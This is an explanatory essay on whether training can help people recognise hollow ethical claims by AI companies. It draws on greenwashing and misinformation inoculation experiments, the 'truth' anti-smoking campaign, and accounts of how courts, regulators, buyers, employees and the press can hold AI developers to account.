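Asking who made a decision and who profited from it helps only people who think to ask. Most people come across a company's claims about its ethics in an advertisement or on a product page, and they will question those claims only if something makes them suspicious.

Psychologists and marketing researchers have tried to teach people to be suspicious of misleading claims, mostly in lessons about advertisements, false news and cigarettes. Even a lesson of about a minute can make people more suspicious, but it is much less certain that such lessons help them tell misleading claims from sound ones.

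### How knowing a tactic changes its effect

In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about how others try to influence them. Once a shopper learns that salespeople flatter their customers, she takes a compliment about a coat as evidence about the salesperson rather than the coat. Friestad and Wright called this shift a change of meaning.

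"The Persuasion Knowledge Model" (Friestad and Wright, 1994) distinguishes persuasion knowledge from knowledge of the topic and knowledge of the persuader. Someone who applies for a job through hiring software has topic knowledge if she understands how a model picks up bias from old hiring records. She knows about the persuader if she has read that the developer's fairness board has never delayed a release. She has persuasion knowledge if she knows that companies sometimes announce such boards when a legislature is considering a bill. A typical course on AI teaches only topic knowledge.

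The change of meaning can also mislead people. The salesperson may sincerely think the coat suits the shopper, who will now ignore good advice.

Inoculation is a way of giving people persuasion knowledge before they need it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccination. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes how people first realise that someone may challenge their beliefs, then meet a weakened form of the challenge together with arguments against it. McGuire's version protected existing beliefs, so it worked as intended only if those beliefs were correct.

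Newer training methods teach people to recognise a misleading tactic rather than a particular misleading claim, so that they can spot it in claims they have never seen. Researchers call this prebunking. Debunking, by contrast, corrects a particular claim after people have seen it. Prebunking seems well suited to AI companies' claims, since nobody can refute a pledge that a company has not yet written. But it can work only if hollow claims share some feature that sound claims lack.

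### Discernment and suspicion

Suppose AI companies make 100 ethical claims, of which 60 are hollow and 40 are sound. Before training, people flag 30 of the hollow claims (50%) and 12 of the sound ones (30%). A course raises these numbers to 48 (80%) and 20 (50%).

After the course, people catch 18 more hollow claims, but a company with a sound claim faces a 50% chance of a false accusation, up from 30%. The share of accusations that are right has stayed at about 71% (30 of 42 before the course, 48 of 68 after it). An evaluator who tested people only on hollow claims would miss the rise in false accusations and report a great success.

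Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates skill from suspicion. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains that people can catch more false claims either by discriminating better or by becoming readier to call anything false. Researchers often measure discrimination by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of hollow claims that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims they flag. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, however many claims they flag.

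In the illustration, d′ rises from 0.52 to 0.84, so the course taught some discernment along with a good deal of suspicion. People now judge 68 of the 100 claims correctly, up from 58. Whether this is good enough depends on how they use their judgments. If a reporter publishes every accusation, as large a share of them will be wrong as before. A city choosing between two suppliers is better off, because it is now 30 percentage points more likely to flag a hollow claim than a sound one, up from 20.

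### The Irish greenwashing experiment

Greenwashing is the practice most similar to ethics washing that researchers have studied in controlled experiments. The most informative experiment is *An experimental test of a greenwashing inoculation intervention* (Timmons, Whelan and Kelly, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), because it included genuine claims.

In a first trial with 206 students, those who took the lesson were better than a control group at identifying all six greenwashed advertisements, and no more suspicious of the two genuine ones.

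The researchers then recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults in Ireland. About 900 of them saw infographics on three tactics: vague claims such as "eco-friendly", claims that a harmful product is better than a worse one, and pictures of nature. They also took a five-question quiz and got feedback on their answers. Together, the infographics and quiz took a median of 59 seconds. Another 900 or so read a short article about climate change. Both groups then judged six real advertisements. Three of these, from Coca-Cola, Ryanair and the oat-milk maker Alpro, were greenwashing according to Britain's advertising regulator and independent reports. The three genuine ones came from KeepCup, Lush and Patagonia.

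| Advertisement | Flagged by control group | Flagged by trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola (greenwashed) | 71.3% | 82.6% |
| Ryanair (greenwashed) | 67.2% | 73.3% |
| Alpro (greenwashed) | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| KeepCup (genuine) | 38.8% | 54.9% |
| Patagonia (genuine) | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Lush (genuine) | 45.3% | 44.5% |

The average hit rate rose from 61% to 67%, and the average false-alarm rate from 43% to 52%. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of 0.44 for the control group and 0.40 for the trained group. At these rates, untrained people would flag 36 hollow claims and 17 sound ones among the 100 claims in the illustration, and trained people would flag 40 and 21. The share of correct accusations would fall from 68% to 66%. Unlike the invented course, which also taught some skill, the real one seems only to have made people more suspicious.

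Trust in genuine brands fell too. The trained group's odds of giving a higher trust rating were about 32% lower than the control group's for KeepCup and Patagonia, and about 20% lower for Coca-Cola and Ryanair. Trust in Lush and Alpro did not change significantly. Willingness to buy followed the same pattern. Yet trained participants were more confident that they had become better at understanding and spotting greenwashing, rating this 5.7 out of 7 on average, against 5.1 in the control group. A public that is more confident without being more accurate would accuse more companies and be harder to correct.

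The lesson may explain the false alarms. KeepCup and Patagonia used nature imagery, which participants had just learned to treat as a warning sign, although honest companies use it too. Four of the five quiz questions described greenwashing, so participants may have come to expect it. They also knew the genuine brands less well than the greenwashed ones, and Timmons and colleagues think familiarity protected Alpro from suspicion.

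A more encouraging comparison comes from another 206 people in the study, who rated the same brands without hearing anything about greenwashing. They trusted all three greenwashed brands more than the trained group did, but did not trust the genuine brands significantly more. The trained group therefore seems more discerning when compared with these people than with the control group, which had read a one-sentence definition of greenwashing and had to consider whether each advertisement fitted it. Perhaps that prompt was enough to make people think, and the tips about tactics mainly added suspicion. However, the study was not designed to test this, and the extra group was small.

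The study also used only three advertisements of each kind, so a single one could noticeably affect the result. Without the Alpro advertisement, the hit rate would have risen by almost 9 points instead of 6. *Consumers struggle to distinguish genuine and 'greenwashed' environmental claims in advertisements*, a summary by the same researchers, concludes that rules about what firms may claim are likely to work better than educating individuals. The study did not test any rules, but its results give little reason to rely on a short lesson.

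The problem could well be worse for AI. A shopper can see that a cup is reusable, but someone using a chatbot can't tell from the screen whether its developer ever delayed a release. Familiarity may also work differently, because the best-known AI companies make some of the most ambitious ethical claims, and recognising their names could make people less sceptical of hollow claims as well as sound ones.

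### Experiments without genuine claims

In *Two interventions for mitigating the harms of greenwashing on consumer perceptions*, Dutta-Powell, Rhee and Wodak (2023) tested a representative sample of 2,352 Australians for the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that advises governments. An environmental group paid for the trial. Participants saw advertisements from three invented energy companies. One said the company's offices ran on green energy, a claim that distracts from its main business. Another invited readers to calculate their own carbon footprint, and the third was about jobs.

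One group first read descriptions of the two greenwashing tactics. Another had to think like a greenwasher and choose the advertisement that would best serve a misleading purpose. A control group got no lesson.

The control group rated the greenwashing companies' environmental credentials at 4.97 out of 7, compared with 3.54 for the company that advertised jobs. The carbon calculator advertisement improved its company's image even though it made no claim about the company's own conduct. Reading about the tactics lowered the greenwashing companies' ratings by 0.58 points, and playing the greenwasher lowered them by 0.61. Participants in both of these groups still leaned slightly towards believing the companies were green.

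The trial could not test whether trust in genuine environmental claims fell, because it included none. Ratings of the company that advertised jobs also fell, though by less, so part of the effect was general suspicion. Dutta-Powell and colleagues acknowledge that their lessons may make people doubt honest environmental claims too.

The carbon calculator resembles responsibility shirking because it shifts attention from what an energy company sells to how its customers live. Both lessons taught people to recognise this tactic, but neither changed how much responsibility they assigned to individuals, companies or governments for dealing with climate change. Recognising an attempt to shift blame may not change whom people hold responsible.

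Debunking has much larger effects. In *Debunking the corporate paint shop* (Brugman, van Huijstee and Droog, 2026), researchers in Amsterdam showed 657 British adults an Instagram advertisement for an invented clothing company, with favourable claims about its record on the environment, gender equality or child labour. Half of the participants then saw a notice that independent fact-checkers had found false information in the post, with a sentence on what the company had really done.

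Participants rated the brand on a scale from −10 to +10 before and after seeing the advertisement. Without the notice, the advertisement improved their opinion by 2.6 points. With it, their opinion ended up 4.3 points lower than before the advertisement. Willingness to buy changed similarly. The researchers had expected some of the advertisement's appeal to survive the correction, as often happens with political and medical misinformation. They suggest that a corrected company loses credibility because it is both the source and the subject of the false claim.

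The correction did the most damage to the claim about child labour, an example of what Brugman and colleagues call bluewashing, or misleading claims about social and economic causes. Floridi's term "ethics bluewashing" concerns digital ethics instead. People had liked the child labour advertisement best at first, and almost everyone agrees that child labour is wrong. A false claim about protecting children from a chatbot might provoke a similar reaction, but a claim about audit procedures probably would not, because few people have strong feelings about audits.

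No participant saw a genuine claim, so this experiment does not show whether trust in honest companies would fall either. A fact-checker identified the misleading claims, so participants did not have to recognise them themselves. The result is relevant mainly to the step in the chain where others learn of the misconduct, because people may turn sharply against a company once a source they trust has exposed it. Brugman and colleagues warn that a false correction could be just as powerful, which would benefit a competitor or a careless campaigner.

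### What research on false news adds

Researchers have tested inoculation far more often on false news than on corporate claims, and they disagree about whether it helps people tell true news from false. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied signal detection theory to earlier experiments with online games that teach players the tricks of misinformation. They found that the games made players more likely to call any news false, without making them better at telling the difference. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a separate test of one of these games, reached a similar conclusion.

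Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford finds the analysis impressive but points out that all the experiments were the research group's own. If they shared a flaw, such as false stories that were too easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it. He also notes that an independent study in 2024 found more scepticism and no better discrimination.

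Other evidence suggests that any benefit may be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one type of inoculation helped people judge false statements that supported delaying climate action, with a small effect size of 0.11. It did not help them judge true statements or false ones that supported action.

Few studies have tested whether the lessons last. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies, of which 35 measured the effect immediately afterwards. A city official might take a course in the spring and read a supplier's ethics statement in the autumn, and these studies provide little evidence of how much she would remember.

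The findings may differ because training improves discernment only when it teaches signs that distinguish misleading claims from honest ones. Conspiracy theories often differ in style from sober news reports, but a greenwashed advertisement can use the same photograph as a genuine one, and two AI companies can publish almost the same principles even though only one follows them. The useful signs of ethics washing, such as whether anyone has ever used the power to stop a product, are mostly found outside the text. A course that teaches people to distrust certain words would probably repeat the Irish result, but teaching them what to look up might avoid it.

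### The "truth" campaign against tobacco companies

A one-minute lesson is a weak test of what the public can learn over several years. The best-known large precedent is "truth", an American advertising campaign that taught teenagers how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and obscured their effects on health. Florida started its version in 1998, and a national campaign followed in 2000. A legal settlement between 46 states and the largest cigarette manufacturers funded the national campaign, according to *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*.

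*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed 16,327 pupils in seven communities between 2000 and 2002. It compared pupils who remembered seeing smoking prevention advertisements often with those who had rarely or never seen them. Among pupils who had never smoked and had firmly decided not to, frequent viewers had more than twice the odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to start smoking. Among those who had tried smoking or were open to it, the odds were 29% higher. Frequent viewers who did not smoke at the start also had 25% lower odds of becoming smokers.

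The same pupils could have seen "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign paid for by the tobacco industry, in which teenagers explained why they did not smoke. Pupils who remembered it well had 76% higher odds of forming an intention to smoke soon, although they were no more likely to start smoking. This suggests that facts about the companies made a difference, but the two campaigns also differed in style, budget and audience.

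The most famous estimate of the national campaign's effect is that it kept 450,000 young people from smoking. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* reports more than 450,000 over four years. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* (Freedman, Nelson and Feldman, 2011) gives "as many as 450,000" between 2000 and 2004, which makes the figure a maximum instead of a minimum. In either case, the figure comes from a comparison with an estimate of how many would have smoked without the campaign, because nobody can directly count the people it kept from starting.

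Florida's anti-smoking programme shows what can happen when such teaching stops. The state cut the programme's budget from $78 million to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and to $1 million by 2003. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) reports surveys of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17 each. The smoking rate fell by 31% during the campaign and by another 15% in the three years after it ended. Between 2004 and 2006 it rose by 21% among those aged 16 and over. It also rose by 7% among all teenagers, but that could have been chance.

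Dietz and colleagues think the effect lasted until the teenagers who had seen the campaign grew up and others who had seen little of it took their place. If so, this kind of understanding has to be taught again to each generation. But they had no comparison state, and the national campaign was still on the air, so Florida's teenagers had not entirely stopped seeing such messages.

The evidence that the "truth" campaign reduced smoking has other weaknesses. Cigarette taxes and bans on smoking in public places also discouraged teenagers from starting. Pupils who dislike smoking may pay more attention to advertisements against it, which would make the advertisements look more effective than they are. Davis and colleagues adjusted for pupils' earlier beliefs and many other differences, but such adjustments are never complete. Their project began as an experiment in which randomly chosen communities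 received extra advertising. The extra advertising barely increased awareness of the campaign and made no significant difference to smoking or beliefs.

A later study, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021), used television ratings to estimate how many advertisements by "truth" and state campaigns had reached American 18-year-olds. Those in areas with more advertising were no less likely to start smoking over the next one or two years. Ratings are a crude measure of what any one person watches, and the campaigns may work better on younger teenagers. Colston and colleagues think the effect was probably real but short-lived.

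Exposing the companies may not have been essential either. The Food and Drug Administration's later campaign, The Real Cost, concentrated on what smoking does to the smoker. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) also linked that campaign to lower odds of starting to smoke.

Even if the "truth" campaign reduced teenage smoking as much as its supporters believe, the researchers didn't measure whether it made tobacco companies behave better. A teenager who recognises that a cigarette company is misleading can refuse to buy cigarettes, but a job applicant screened by software has no such choice, because the employer bought it.

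The anti-tobacco campaign also did not have to teach people to tell one company from another. Every brand was dangerous, so a teenager who distrusted everything a tobacco company said about cigarettes would have lost very little. AI developers differ more in how carefully they test their products, so blanket distrust would do more harm. The campaign is still good evidence that a large public can learn to see an industry as manipulative.

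### AI literacy and attitudes to AI companies

The few experiments on AI test something adjacent to recognition. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine buying insurance from an invented health insurer that said it did, or did not, use AI. Later they fell ill, and the insurer paid less than they had expected. They then learned whether it had really used AI to calculate the payment. Their average attitude to the insurer, on a scale from 1 to 7, was low in every case:

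| | The insurer used AI | The insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It had said that it used AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| It had said that it did not | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that people punish a company for hiding its use of AI but not for falsely claiming to use it. They compare an insurer that hid its AI (2.12) with one that truthfully said it had none (3.39), and an insurer that falsely claimed to use AI (2.44) with one that truthfully said it did (2.49). But in each comparison both companies told customers the same thing and only one used AI, so the results can't separate dislike of lying from dislike of AI.

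Comparing companies that did the same thing gives nearly the opposite result. Among insurers that used AI, the one that denied using it scored 0.37 points lower than the honest one. Among those that did not, the one that falsely claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower than the honest one. False claims of using AI no longer look harmless, although some of the 0.95-point gap may come from people who dislike any company that advertises AI.

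The experiment concerns AI washing, not ethics washing, and participants didn't have to detect it because they learned the truth on the next screen. The study suggests that people care about being misled once they know, as participants did in the Amsterdam experiment. People might react differently to a company that misstated its safety testing instead of its use of AI.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. The pattern appeared in a comparison of 27 countries and among students deciding whether to use AI for their assignments. Few people expect this pattern. When Tully, Longoni and Appel asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose customers who knew more about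 AI.

Tully and colleagues measured what people actually knew about AI, mostly with tests of 17 or 25 questions, rather than what they said they knew. They think people who knew less were keener to use AI because it seemed magical to them. For example, someone may feel awe at a program that predicts whether a joke is funny, as if it had a sense of humour, and want to use it, but knowing that it matches patterns reduces that awe. When the task did not seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were keener to use AI.

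Understanding AI better could help people recognise exaggerated claims about what it can do. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that advertising AI's "magic" may lead consumers to overestimate it, and raises the question for marketers of where excitement becomes deception. People who find AI less magical should be harder to fool in this way, but the studies measured willingness to use AI, not the ability to detect exaggeration.

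Technical knowledge of AI offers little help against ethics washing. People who knew more about AI generally considered it more ethical and more capable, and feared it less, so moral doubts do not explain why they were less keen on it. Someone who understands the technology and thinks well of it might even be more willing to accept a developer's assurances. This is only a correlation, as is the weaker outrage among Norwegian technology workers who said they knew AI well, but it counts against the hope that technical knowledge alone makes people suspicious of developers.

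### The missing experiment on ethics washing

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people can learn to recognise ethics washing by AI companies. In the closest work, researchers are still trying to define and measure AI washing. Strunk, Nissen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conceptualizing AI Washing*, interviewed consumers about how they react to it. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) lists as an open question how to objectively measure the gap between a company's claims about AI and its actual use of AI.

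An experiment on ethics washing would need claims whose quality is already known. The Irish researchers could rely on an advertising regulator's rulings, but no regulator has sorted AI companies' ethical claims into hollow and sound. A panel of people with different views of the industry could do this by comparing companies' old promises with their later conduct, discarding any claim the panel could not agree on. With twenty hollow and twenty sound claims, the result would depend much less on any single claim than it did in the Irish experiment.

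Some of the misleading claims and some of the sound ones should come from the same company, so that participants cannot succeed just by disliking that company. Anthropic's pledge to pause training, which many people took to be firmer than it was, could appear beside its promise to build safeguards against help with biological weapons, which it carried out. The researchers should replace the companies' names with invented ones to remove the effect of familiarity. Each claim would come with a small folder of evidence, such as the board's rules, the policy's footnotes and a record of past releases, which participants could open or ignore.

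The researchers would randomly divide the participants into five groups. One would learn how AI models work, and another would learn the common tactics of ethics washing. A third would practise checking promises against evidence, with equal numbers of sound and empty promises. A fourth would read an unrelated article of the same length. The fifth would get no lesson and would rate only their trust in each company. The researchers would not mention ethics washing to this group, because mentioning greenwashing may have changed people's judgments in Ireland.

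Everyone else would say whether each claim was hollow, how sure they were and how much they trusted the company. They would repeat this with new claims three months later. The researchers would report hits and false alarms separately. The training would have worked if people caught more hollow claims without accusing more careful companies, and if their confidence rose no more than their accuracy. Counting how many people opened the folders would also be useful. If few did, but those few became much more accurate, the obstacle would be time or interest more than ability.

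The sample should include reporters and officials who buy software for cities, as well as members of the public. The reporters and officials have more reason to open the folder, and their judgments affect more people. If only these two groups improved, it would make sense to spend more of the training budget on newsrooms and purchasing offices than on a general public campaign.

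## How recognition turns into consequences for developers

A city official who has learned to check a supplier's promises can refuse to buy its software, but a newspaper reader with the same skill can do very little alone. Other people have to hear of the problem and care about it, and at least one of them must have the power to penalize the developer.

If each of the four steps from recognition to changed conduct succeeded half the time once the previous one had, the whole chain would succeed about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). A course that raised the chance of recognition from 50% to 80% would increase this to only 10%. If nobody with power will act, the chance is zero no matter how many people recognize what the company is doing.

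Effort helps most at the weakest link. If three links each succeed 90% of the time and the fourth only 10%, the whole chain succeeds in 7.3% of cases. Raising the weak link's success rate by ten percentage points doubles that to 14.6%, while raising a strong link's rate by the same amount gives only 8.1%.

A case can also reach more than one institution. If five institutions each independently had the same 6.25% chance of changing the developer's conduct, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 28%. Institutions often learn of a problem from the same news report, so the gain is smaller in practice.

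### Why business loses when people are watching

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) argues from his research on takeover rules in Europe and Japan that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence managers have over its rules. He calls the politics of neglected issues "quiet". On these issues, politicians rely on companies for expertise and may hand the question to a committee that includes managers or people those managers have chosen.

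If nobody is following a bill to audit hiring software, legislators may let the developer's engineers decide what an auditor can examine. Once rejected applicants appear on the evening news, a legislator who weakens the bill has to explain why.

An article in American Affairs cites supporting evidence from the political scientist Mark Smith, who examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But businesses often unite on issues that voters already notice, so Smith's result is weaker evidence about a single company that wants to change one definition in a bill.

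Business can also win when the public is paying attention. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) describes how Swiss business associations defeated an inheritance tax in a popular vote by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. It also points out that the public's attention is limited and that it can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. Attention works through the news media, so it is less effective when people with different politics get entirely different news.

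Culpepper's theory requires voters to care and politicians to think that voters are watching, but it doesn't require many voters to understand the details. His later work with Taeku Lee on corporate scandals suggests how people who know little can still help to produce a detailed law. In Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, an interview with both men, Culpepper describes how Senator Carl Levin investigated Goldman Sachs after the financial crisis. The bank gave investigators two million emails, apparently expecting that nobody would read them all. Levin's staff went through them and found employees crudely disparaging an investment that the bank was selling to its own clients.

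Almost everyone understands what it means to sell customers something you think is bad, even though few people understand such investments. Within days of the 2010 hearing, Republican senators stopped blocking the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial reform, although they still disliked it. Part of the victory was temporary, because in 2018 Congress exempted more banks from some of the rules. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

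Culpepper and Lee also ran experiments in which people read real news stories about scandals. Across several countries and industries, support for regulating companies was higher among readers than among people who had not seen the stories. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to raise support the most, but plain accounts of what a company had done raised it about as much. Reporters who cover AI may therefore not need a sympathetic victim for the public to listen. However, these experiments measured opinions, and a change of opinion can fade before a legislature votes.

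Public concern is sometimes too weak to produce a law. *Billionaire Backlash*, the California Review of Books' review of Culpepper and Lee's book, recounts their example of Exxon, whose own scientists had warned it about climate change. Americans were concerned but not very angry, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's bills kept failing against the oil industry's lobbying. In *book review billionaire backlash*, Karpf understands Culpepper and Lee to argue that scandals put more pressure on politicians when the issue is not already partisan.

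### When published information changes behaviour

Governments often try to start this process by requiring companies to publish information. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eight American disclosure policies to find out why only some changed companies' behaviour. They found that disclosure works only when people use the information in choices they already make, and the company notices those choices and finds it worthwhile to respond. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, call this use and response the most important condition for success.

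People use information when it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they decide, and is easy to understand. Companies respond when people's reactions affect profits or reputation and managers can tell what caused those reactions. Only two of the eight policies did well on both counts: corporate financial reports and the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants must display in their windows.

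Diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade when they choose where to eat, and the owner soon notices if customers stay away. Fung, Graham and Weil cite early research which found that after grading began, hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. The finding on illness has not held up well. In 2019 the law professor Daniel Ho and two colleagues showed that a large salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced could explain the fall in hospital cases, which also occurred in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

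Workers benefited much less from a rule requiring employers to provide safety sheets on hazardous chemicals. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the information. Many could neither change jobs easily nor persuade their managers to use other chemicals. Job applicants are in a similar position if an employer tells them software will screen them, because understanding the notice does not give them another way to apply.

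The employer does have a choice, so an audit of the hiring software could influence its decision if the results come before it signs the contract. A report published on the day a product is released may be too late. The developer also needs to know why it lost a sale. If the employer doesn't say, the developer may blame its price and leave the software unchanged.

Even people who use the information may use it for a different purpose than the government intended. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes shoppers who used nutrition labels to cut calories and lose weight but did not reduce the saturated fats linked to heart disease. A company choosing an AI model might likewise read a developer's safety report just to learn how capable the model is.

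### Seeing a system without having power over it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that being able to look inside an algorithm isn't enough to govern it. Exposure works by shame only if those exposed are vulnerable to it, and some companies, such as those that trade in personal data, have survived a lot of criticism. A company can also hide something by publishing too much, as Goldman Sachs seems to have tried to do with its emails. If misconduct continues after everyone has seen it, the public may just become more cynical.

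One reply is that most people do not need to look inside the system, because others can do it for them. *Full Disclosure* cites a 1975 law that makes American banks publish data on their mortgage lending, including borrowers' race and income. Few people consult the data before choosing a bank, but community groups, economists and regulators studied the data, found strong evidence of racial discrimination and pressed banks to change.

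The banks were most responsive when they wanted to merge, because regulators could consider their lending record before approving the merger. The intermediaries' knowledge mattered because the law let regulators refuse. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* similarly concludes that pollution disclosure rules often failed to change behaviour, and that those relying on legal mechanisms showed more promise than those relying on persuasion or economic pressure.

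Ananny and Crawford are therefore right that seeing a system does not by itself give anyone power over it. But this is a reason to connect information to institutions that have power, not to stop publishing it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) add in *Transparent to whom?* that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. For mortgages, that audience was fairly small.

### Who can make a developer pay

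Each institution needs different knowledge, and hardly any of them needs to know how to build a model.

| Institution | What it must understand | Where it can get that knowledge | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | What a bill's definitions and exemptions would let a developer avoid | Technical staff, independent experts, hearings | Pass laws, demand documents |
| Court | What the developer knew, controlled and tested | Expert witnesses, training for judges | Award damages, order changes |
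| State attorney general | Which existing laws the company may have broken | Investigators, hired experts, complaints | Sue, negotiate binding terms |
| Regulator | Whether a product does what the company claims | Staff technologists, inspections, insiders' tips | Issue orders and, under some laws, fines |
| Public buyer | What evidence to demand before signing | Procurement rules shared with other buyers | Refuse or end a contract |
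| Investor | Which claims and risks affect the company's value | Financial filings, analysts | Sell shares, vote, sue |
| Employee | Whether the company does what it promised | Their own work | Refuse, resign, report misconduct |
| Press | Which claims documents or tests could disprove | Specialist reporters, sources, training | Publish |

Legislatures have broad powers, but their members cannot be experts in everything they regulate. In Carnegie Council's *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach complained that decision-makers typically had a poor understanding of how and why people build AI systems. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to explain technical subjects until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The Goldman Sachs hearing shows what patient staff can achieve, but Levin's staff could read the emails only because he had the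 power to demand them.

Judges learn most of what they know about a technology from the two sides and their experts. The Federal Judicial Center, which trains American federal judges, published an introduction to AI for them in 2023. Such training helps a judge notice when an expert is avoiding a question, but much of the reasoning about responsibility is ordinary legal reasoning. The judge in the Workday case did not need to know how a model learns to ask whether employers had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday. Courts can also order a developer to hand over internal documents, which few other outsiders can do.

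State attorneys general can act without a new law on AI. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised that the software made serious errors less than once in 100,000 times. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate. In a settlement in September 2024, the company agreed to explain how it calculated such figures, but it denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. To investigate the claim, Paxton's office had to know enough to ask how the company defined a serious error and who had counted the errors.

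Public buyers have leverage that voters lack, because AI companies want to sell to them. A small city cannot afford its own AI experts, but it can copy another city's questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies led by the city of San José and unrelated to the research organisation GovAI, publishes standard contract terms and a form on which suppliers describe how they trained and tested their systems. This way, one person who understands AI can help hundreds of purchasing offices. Each office still needs someone to read the completed form and reject bad answers.

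A worried official also needs a way to reach whoever signs the contract. In *Sceptical by design*, Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026) argue that doubt has an effect only when it concerns the right part of a system and reaches someone with the authority to act. According to figures they cite, three quarters of organisations have rules on using AI, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. They suggest asking managers for one case from the past year in which an internal doubt changed a decision about using AI. A city could ask its suppliers and its own managers the same question.

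Investors can threaten a company's access to money. In June 2026 the political podcaster Justin Kempf said that companies had long avoided the stock market to escape its disclosure rules, but that AI companies now needed the capital (Kempf, *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*). Shareholders can use those disclosures, but they may want a faster release rather than a safer one. They may also be outvoted. In 2024 a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines failed with about 37% of the vote. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

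Employees are often the first to recognise a broken promise, and the best engineers have power over developers because they are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in 2025. Employees do not always use their power to make a company more careful. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had dismissed for not being candid with it. He returned within days.

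The press can only publish, but its reporting can trigger all the other consequences for developers. In May 2024 the news site *Vox* reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise it. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. The reporter needed leaked documents and an understanding of employment contracts rather than of AI. The company also had reason to worry about what its remaining staff would think.

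### Regulators and false claims about AI

Two US agencies have used laws much older than AI to punish companies for false claims about it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. That September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced five cases. One was against DoNotPay, which agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one.

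These cases are mostly about AI washing or what a product can do. Investigators can settle such questions by examining the product, but they cannot test a promise to put people first. American courts have often treated a company's statements about its ethics as aspirations that investors should not rely on. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's code of ethics.

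An ethical claim is easier to punish when it is specific. IntelliVision advertised that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this, and IntelliVision agreed to stop making such claims unless it had reliable tests. This is probably as close as the agency has come to acting against ethics washing. To bring the case, the agency needed staff who knew what a test for bias should look like. The case may have led other companies to use vaguer language.

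This work continued after the change of administration in January 2025. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed its customers' purchases, when contract workers did it by hand. In August the FTC completed an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said an independent test had found the detector 53% accurate on general text.

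In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC said the order burdened AI innovation. Companies that lied about their own AI still risked a federal case, but the FTC had become less willing to hold developers responsible for what customers might do with their tools.

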